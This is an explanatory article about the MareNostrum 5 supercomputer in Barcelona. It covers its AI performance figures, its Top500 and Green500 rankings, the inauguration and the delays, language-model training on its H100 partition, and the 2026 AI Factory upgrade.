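HPCwire did not report the number format behind Nvidia's figure, but it works out at 4 petaflops per H100. This matches Nvidia's advertised speed for the chip with 8-bit numbers and "sparsity". With sparsity, programmers set two of every four weights in a neural network to zero and the chip skips them, but the advertised speed includes the skipped operations. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed and sparsity doubles it again, which accounts for the factor of four between Nvidia's figure and BSC's.

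Both figures are theoretical peaks. The HPL-MxP figure was measured with a variant of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic with low-precision numbers and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. BSC ran it on 1,080 nodes and reached a little over 40% of the 16-bit peak. This is the most informative of the three AI figures for comparing machines, although the benchmark solves equations rather than training a neural network.

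BSC also timed the training of ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network. Training took 41 minutes on 16 nodes and just under 11 minutes on 78. The larger run was 3.8 times as fast with 4.9 times as many nodes, and used only 2% more energy. Large language models scale well up to 64 nodes, or 256 H100s, according to Vicente. At 128 nodes they start to lose efficiency, and in larger runs the file system can become the bottleneck.

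### The Top500 record

The Top500 ranks the two partitions as separate machines. TOP500's pages for them and its June 2026 list give the following record.

| List | Accelerated partition: rank | Linpack, petaflops | General-purpose partition: rank | Linpack, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 8 | 138.20 | 19 | 40.10 |
| June 2024 | 8 | 175.30 | 22 | 40.10 |
| November 2024 | 11 | 175.30 | 35 | 40.10 |
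| June 2025 | 14 | 175.30 | 45 | 40.10 |
| November 2025 | 14 | 175.30 | Between 45 and 61 | 40.10 |
| June 2026 | 16 | 175.30 | 61 | 40.10 |

The accelerated partition kept 8th place in June 2024 only because its score had risen by 27%. The increase put it ahead of Summit, an American machine, while the Swiss machine Alps entered the list above both. Adding the two partitions' scores together would not have improved the rank, since Leonardo was 7th with 241.20 petaflops.

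The later decline is normal for a machine whose hardware stays the same while other computing centres buy newer chips. The general-purpose partition fell faster because it competed with a growing number of machines with graphics processors. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reported that all its operational machines were still in the Top500 in November 2026. That list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), so the accelerated partition has probably stayed close to 16th place. The leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is more than 12 times as fast.

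### Is it the greenest supercomputer in Europe?

The Green500 list does not support MareNostrum 5's reputation as Europe's greenest supercomputer. The list ranks the Top500 machines by Linpack performance in gigaflops (millionths of a petaflop) per watt.

The reputation had some basis in November 2023. The first Linpack run used 2,560 kilowatts, which works out at 54.0 gigaflops per watt, and Girona said the accelerated partition ranked 5th in the Green500. It was just ahead of LUMI, at 53.4, and well ahead of Leonardo, at about 32. For the first run, BSC had either used only some of the nodes or kept the chips at low power. The 2024 run was 27% faster but used 62% more power, 4,159 kilowatts, so efficiency fell to 42.15 gigaflops per watt. The Green500 lists 48.32, from a separate run that BSC tuned for efficiency.

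That figure put the partition 58th in the June 2026 Green500 list, behind more than thirty European machines. Some of those machines are newer, but one of them, LUMI, is older. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) notes that small systems have a slight advantage because efficiency tends to fall with size. That advantage can't explain why JUPITER in Germany ranks higher, at 63.3 gigaflops per watt, because it is almost six times as fast as the accelerated partition.

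Including the general-purpose partition weakens the claim further. That partition drew 5,753 kilowatts during the test, more than the accelerated partition, but ran at less than a quarter of the speed. Together, the two partitions achieved about 22 gigaflops per watt.

How green a supercomputer is also depends on its building and electricity supply, which the Green500 does not measure. BSC promised to run MareNostrum 5 entirely on green energy and to reuse its heat. EuroHPC expected cooling and other overheads to add less than 8% to the computers' own electricity use. By those measures the machine may well be clean to run, but nobody could call it the greenest unless other European centres published comparable figures.

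## From the inauguration in December 2023 to regular use and the 2026 AI upgrade

BSC inaugurated MareNostrum 5 on 21 December 2023, about five weeks after it entered the Top500. Researchers began using it at the end of April 2024, forty months later than BSC had planned in 2019.

### The ceremony

BSC held the invitation-only ceremony in an auditorium at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and streamed it online. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the president of the Catalan government, Pere Aragonès, spoke. Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's department for digital policy, also attended.

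Sánchez said the machine would serve basic research, support companies, and train scientists and technicians. According to La Moncloa's *Sánchez stresses the role of MareNostrum 5 in boosting the EU's reindustrialisation* (2023), he also expected the centre to help Europe produce 20% of the world's semiconductors. He put the machine's speed at more than 200 petaflops, the planned figure, but the two large partitions had reached only 178.30 petaflops in the November test.

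Aragonès told the audience that each of the machine's 4,500 chips had twice the power of the first MareNostrum. The ratio is closer to 1.4 by BSC's figures, which give a peak of 58 teraflops for one of the chips, an H100, and 42.3 for the first MareNostrum in 2004. The Government of Catalonia's *President Aragonès*, a press release from the same day, lists uses such as designing drugs and vaccines, identifying types of cancer and modelling cars without a wind tunnel. Aragonès also promised his government's full support for a MareNostrum 6.

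On its invitation page, *MareNostrum5 Inauguration* (2023), the Barcelona Supercomputing Center promised European scientists and industry access to large partitions and "next-generation technologies". Neither government's account of the inauguration gave a date for the first users.

### From pre-production to regular use

Pre-production began on 29 April 2024, 130 days after the inauguration. For a month, researchers ran their real projects while BSC's staff handled problems. BSC invited everyone who had already won computing time, about 180 projects and more than 1,600 people. They sent over 530 support requests in a week, and BSC solved three-quarters of them. More than a quarter of the requests were about making programs faster or getting them to run on the new machine.

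EuroHPC formally accepted the machine later, confirming that the supplier had delivered what EuroHPC ordered. When pre-production started, BSC told users that work would continue without interruption after acceptance, so the machine had not yet been accepted. EuroHPC and BSC do not seem to have announced the acceptance date. EuroHPC must wait four years from that date before it can dispose of the machine, so it cannot do so before the spring of 2028.

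By October 2024, Girona counted 575 projects, 1,860 users and more than 10 million submitted jobs. EuroHPC's European calls accounted for 118 of the projects (about a fifth) and 319 of the users (about a sixth). EuroHPC is entitled to half the machine's time, but these shares don't measure how much it used, because a few large projects can use more time than hundreds of small ones.

Some simulations soon ran much faster than they had on MareNostrum 4. BSC's engineers simulated a hydrogen injector for an aircraft engine in less than 24 hours on 100 general-purpose nodes, a job that had taken more than two days on the old machine. Predicting the pollutants in aircraft emissions took under 48 hours instead of almost a week, with the chemistry calculated on the accelerated partition.

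### Where the forty months went

| When | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machine running on 31 December 2020 | First users on 29 April 2024 |
| Mid-2021 | Parts ready for installation by the end of 2021 | EuroHPC published the second tender in December 2021 |
| June 2022 | First Top500 entry in June 2023 | First entry in November 2023 |

Most of the delay came before EuroHPC signed the contract with Atos's company Bull on 16 June 2022. The hope at signing was for a first ranking a year later, already about two and a half years after the original date for a running machine. The ranking came five months later than hoped, in November 2023, so by this measure roughly six-sevenths of the delay up to then predated the contract. EuroHPC later charged damages for late delivery, so it held the contractor responsible for at least some of the rest.

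The first users started using the machine five and a half months after its first ranking. Some gap is normal, because a machine can run Linpack well before its storage, software and user accounts are ready for hundreds of projects.

The cancelled tender explains only part of the delay before the contract, because the original date was hardly realistic even without a dispute. The 2019 schedule allowed thirteen months from the opening of the first tender to a running machine. The same steps took almost twenty-nine months in the second attempt, even though EuroHPC used a simpler procedure and had only one bid to assess.

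A comparison with LUMI and Leonardo gives a better estimate of how long the dispute delayed MareNostrum 5. All three were due by the end of 2020, went through the same call for tenders and were affected by the pandemic. LUMI opened about a year and a half late, in June 2022, and Leonardo nearly two years late, in November 2022. MareNostrum 5 opened 18 months after LUMI and 13 months after Leonardo, so the failed purchase probably delayed it by 13 to 18 months.

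The dates of the two tenders support that estimate. The Bull contract was signed twelve and a half months after the first tender was cancelled on 28 May 2021. The first tender had already fallen behind by then. Lenovo was challenging the Leonardo award in court in December 2020, at least five months before the vote on Barcelona. Together, the two periods total about 18 months.

These comparisons use inauguration dates, which are a poor guide to when researchers could start work. In Barcelona they could start four months after the inauguration, and the gap may have been longer or shorter at the other two sites.

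### Did waiting buy a faster machine?

The case for the delay is that chips improved in the meantime. EuroHPC asked for a peak of at least 200 petaflops in the first tender, and the two working partitions now have about 306. A faster machine that starts late can eventually overtake a slower one that starts on time. How long it takes depends on the head start:

200 × (*t* + 13) = 306 × *t*, so *t* ≈ 25 months.

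Here *t* is the number of months after the faster machine's first users arrive, and 13 months is the lower estimate of the time lost. MareNostrum 5 would have caught up with the hypothetical earlier machine in about May 2026. If the earlier machine had a head start of 18 months, MareNostrum 5 would catch up after 34 months, in early 2027. Both dates fall well within a supercomputer's life, which suggests that researchers will get more computing in total than if the first tender had succeeded.

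But 200 petaflops was the minimum, and the bidders in 2021 may have offered more. If the winning design had reached 250, even with the shorter head start, the break-even point would move to 58 months after the first users, or early 2029, by which time BSC may well be replacing the machine.

Leonardo's performance gives reason to expect an offer above the minimum. EuroHPC bought Leonardo in the first round, and it still performs 12% better on Linpack than MareNostrum 5's two large partitions combined.

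Total computing also leaves out the value of getting results sooner. A doctoral student who needed the machine in 2022 doesn't benefit from extra capacity in 2027. Since next year's chips are nearly always better, the same argument could justify putting off any computer purchase indefinitely. EuroHPC could instead have bought a machine in 2021 and extended it later, as it has now done with the one it bought in 2022.

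### Training language models on the H100s

BSC's language technology group planned a family of language models trained on 7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 35 languages. The first models were to have 7, 22 and 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a second stage, the group wanted to try other designs, including "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

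A hardware fault is almost certain during a training run that lasts weeks, so the group first made sure it could stop a run and resume it from a saved copy. It also tested whether it could move a model from 128 nodes to 64 without spoiling the training. One week of tuning then made training 65% faster.

The group estimated that the 7-billion-parameter model would need a month on 128 nodes, which have 512 H100s. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the whole run needs

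6 × 7 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations.

At their 16-bit peak of one petaflop each, 512 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days. The estimate therefore assumes that they reach around 22% of their peak. Moving data within and between the chips accounts for most of the loss.

The 40-billion-parameter model needs 5.7 times as much arithmetic for the same text. Training it on 512 nodes, nearly half of the accelerated partition, would take about six weeks at the same efficiency. Efficiency could be lower on that many nodes, and BSC was still testing this in October 2024. Few other projects could get such a large share of the machine for that long.

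According to Girona's presentation, the 128-node run had not started yet, and the work on 512 nodes was only a test, though a promising one. BSC released models from this programme as Salamandra and ALIA, the largest with 40 billion parameters.

### The BSC AI Factory

In December 2024, the European Commission chose Barcelona as one of the first seven "AI Factories". An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre that also offers companies training, data and technical help for developing AI. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC to host one of seven European AI factories* put the investment at almost €198 million, including €98 million from the Commission, almost €62 million from the Spanish government and €14 million from Catalonia. Portugal, Türkiye and Romania are partners and presumably cover most of the remaining €24 million.

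According to *Barcelona will host one of the seven AI innovation factories in Europe*, everything was due to be fully operational by the end of 2025. Services started in April 2025, but on the existing hardware. ESA PhilabNet Spain's *BSC AI Factory* shows that users of the AI Factory were still getting the original H100 partition in the first half of 2026. All services are free until March 2028 for startups, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies, although the machine's commercial users were supposed to pay a market price.

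EuroHPC did not publish the call for new hardware until 29 July 2025. Bidders had 48 days, until 15 September, to respond, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of the AI upgrade* (2025). On 26 January 2026, EuroHPC announced a contract with a consortium led by Fsas Technologies, a subsidiary of Japan's Fujitsu, and the Spanish telecommunications group Telefónica. The purchase took six months from call to contract, about as long as the second tender for the original machine.

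The budget of about €129 million covers buying, installing and maintaining the system. EuroHPC pays half, this time from the Digital Europe Programme, and Spain, Portugal and Türkiye pay the other half, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026). The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital put the contribution of the Spanish and Catalan governments at €60 million. That leaves about €4.5 million for Portugal and Türkiye together, compared with €22.5 million for the original machine. Computing time will again be allocated in proportion to investment, so their combined share should be about 3.5% on the extension, compared with about 15% on the original machine.

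### Separate partitions for training and inference

The upgrade consists of one partition for training language models and another for inference, which means running finished models. In training, hundreds or thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step, so a slow network delays them all. In inference, a small group of chips can handle each request separately, but the user is waiting for the answer. The chips produce it one token at a time and have to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

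Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation named four American suppliers: Supermicro for hardware, IBM and VAST for storage, and Nvidia for both hardware and software. The only European company it named was Telefónica, which does not make supercomputers. Even after the 2021 quarrel over European industry, EuroHPC gave this contract to a consortium without a European computer manufacturer.

Some of the new equipment is going into BSC's headquarters, next to the original machine, and some into the Torre Girona chapel, which housed the earlier MareNostrums. *英伟达将在欧洲部署35台全新AI超级计算机* (科技刀哥, 2026) identified the hardware as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and GB200 NVL4 systems. Both combine graphics processors with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processors, so Barcelona's researchers may finally get the Grace chips that BSC had planned for one of the small partitions.

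BSC expects up to 20 exaflops for training and 33 for inference, but the number format behind these figures is unclear. If the training figure is for 16-bit numbers, the upgrade has about 4.5 times the AI peak of the H100 partition. If it is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, the upgrade would be only slightly faster than the original machine, for which Nvidia claimed 18 exaflops. The inference figure is probably for even shorter numbers. BSC has not published a measured result, so the actual speedup is unknown.

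### The opening announced for October 2026

The Spanish ministry expected installation in the first half of 2026. In late September, Noticia's *Глава Nvidia приедет в Барселону на открытие новых ИИ-мощностей MareNostrum 5* (2026) announced an opening for 13 October, with speeches by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and BSC's director, Mateo Valero. The venue was the same university building as in 2023.

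It is unclear whether the ceremony went ahead or whether Huang came. On 22 October, nine days after the planned date, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (Rojas, 2026) still described the extension as "upcoming", drawing on an Nvidia blog post from that week. The new partitions were therefore probably not yet open to users. Even if they had opened on 13 October, they would have been more than nine months behind the AI Factory's original timetable.

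The AI Factory has meanwhile found customers for its existing hardware. Rojas reported that it had provided more than 800 services, which can be training courses as well as computing time, to companies and public bodies since April 2025. One user, Qatium, trained models on MareNostrum 5 for its water-management software, which more than 250 utilities in 16 countries use. In October 2026, the AI Factory invited applications for a €2.3 million programme for 100 startups. Each company gets 14 weeks of mentoring and access to MareNostrum 5, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches AI accelerator for 100 startups* (2026).
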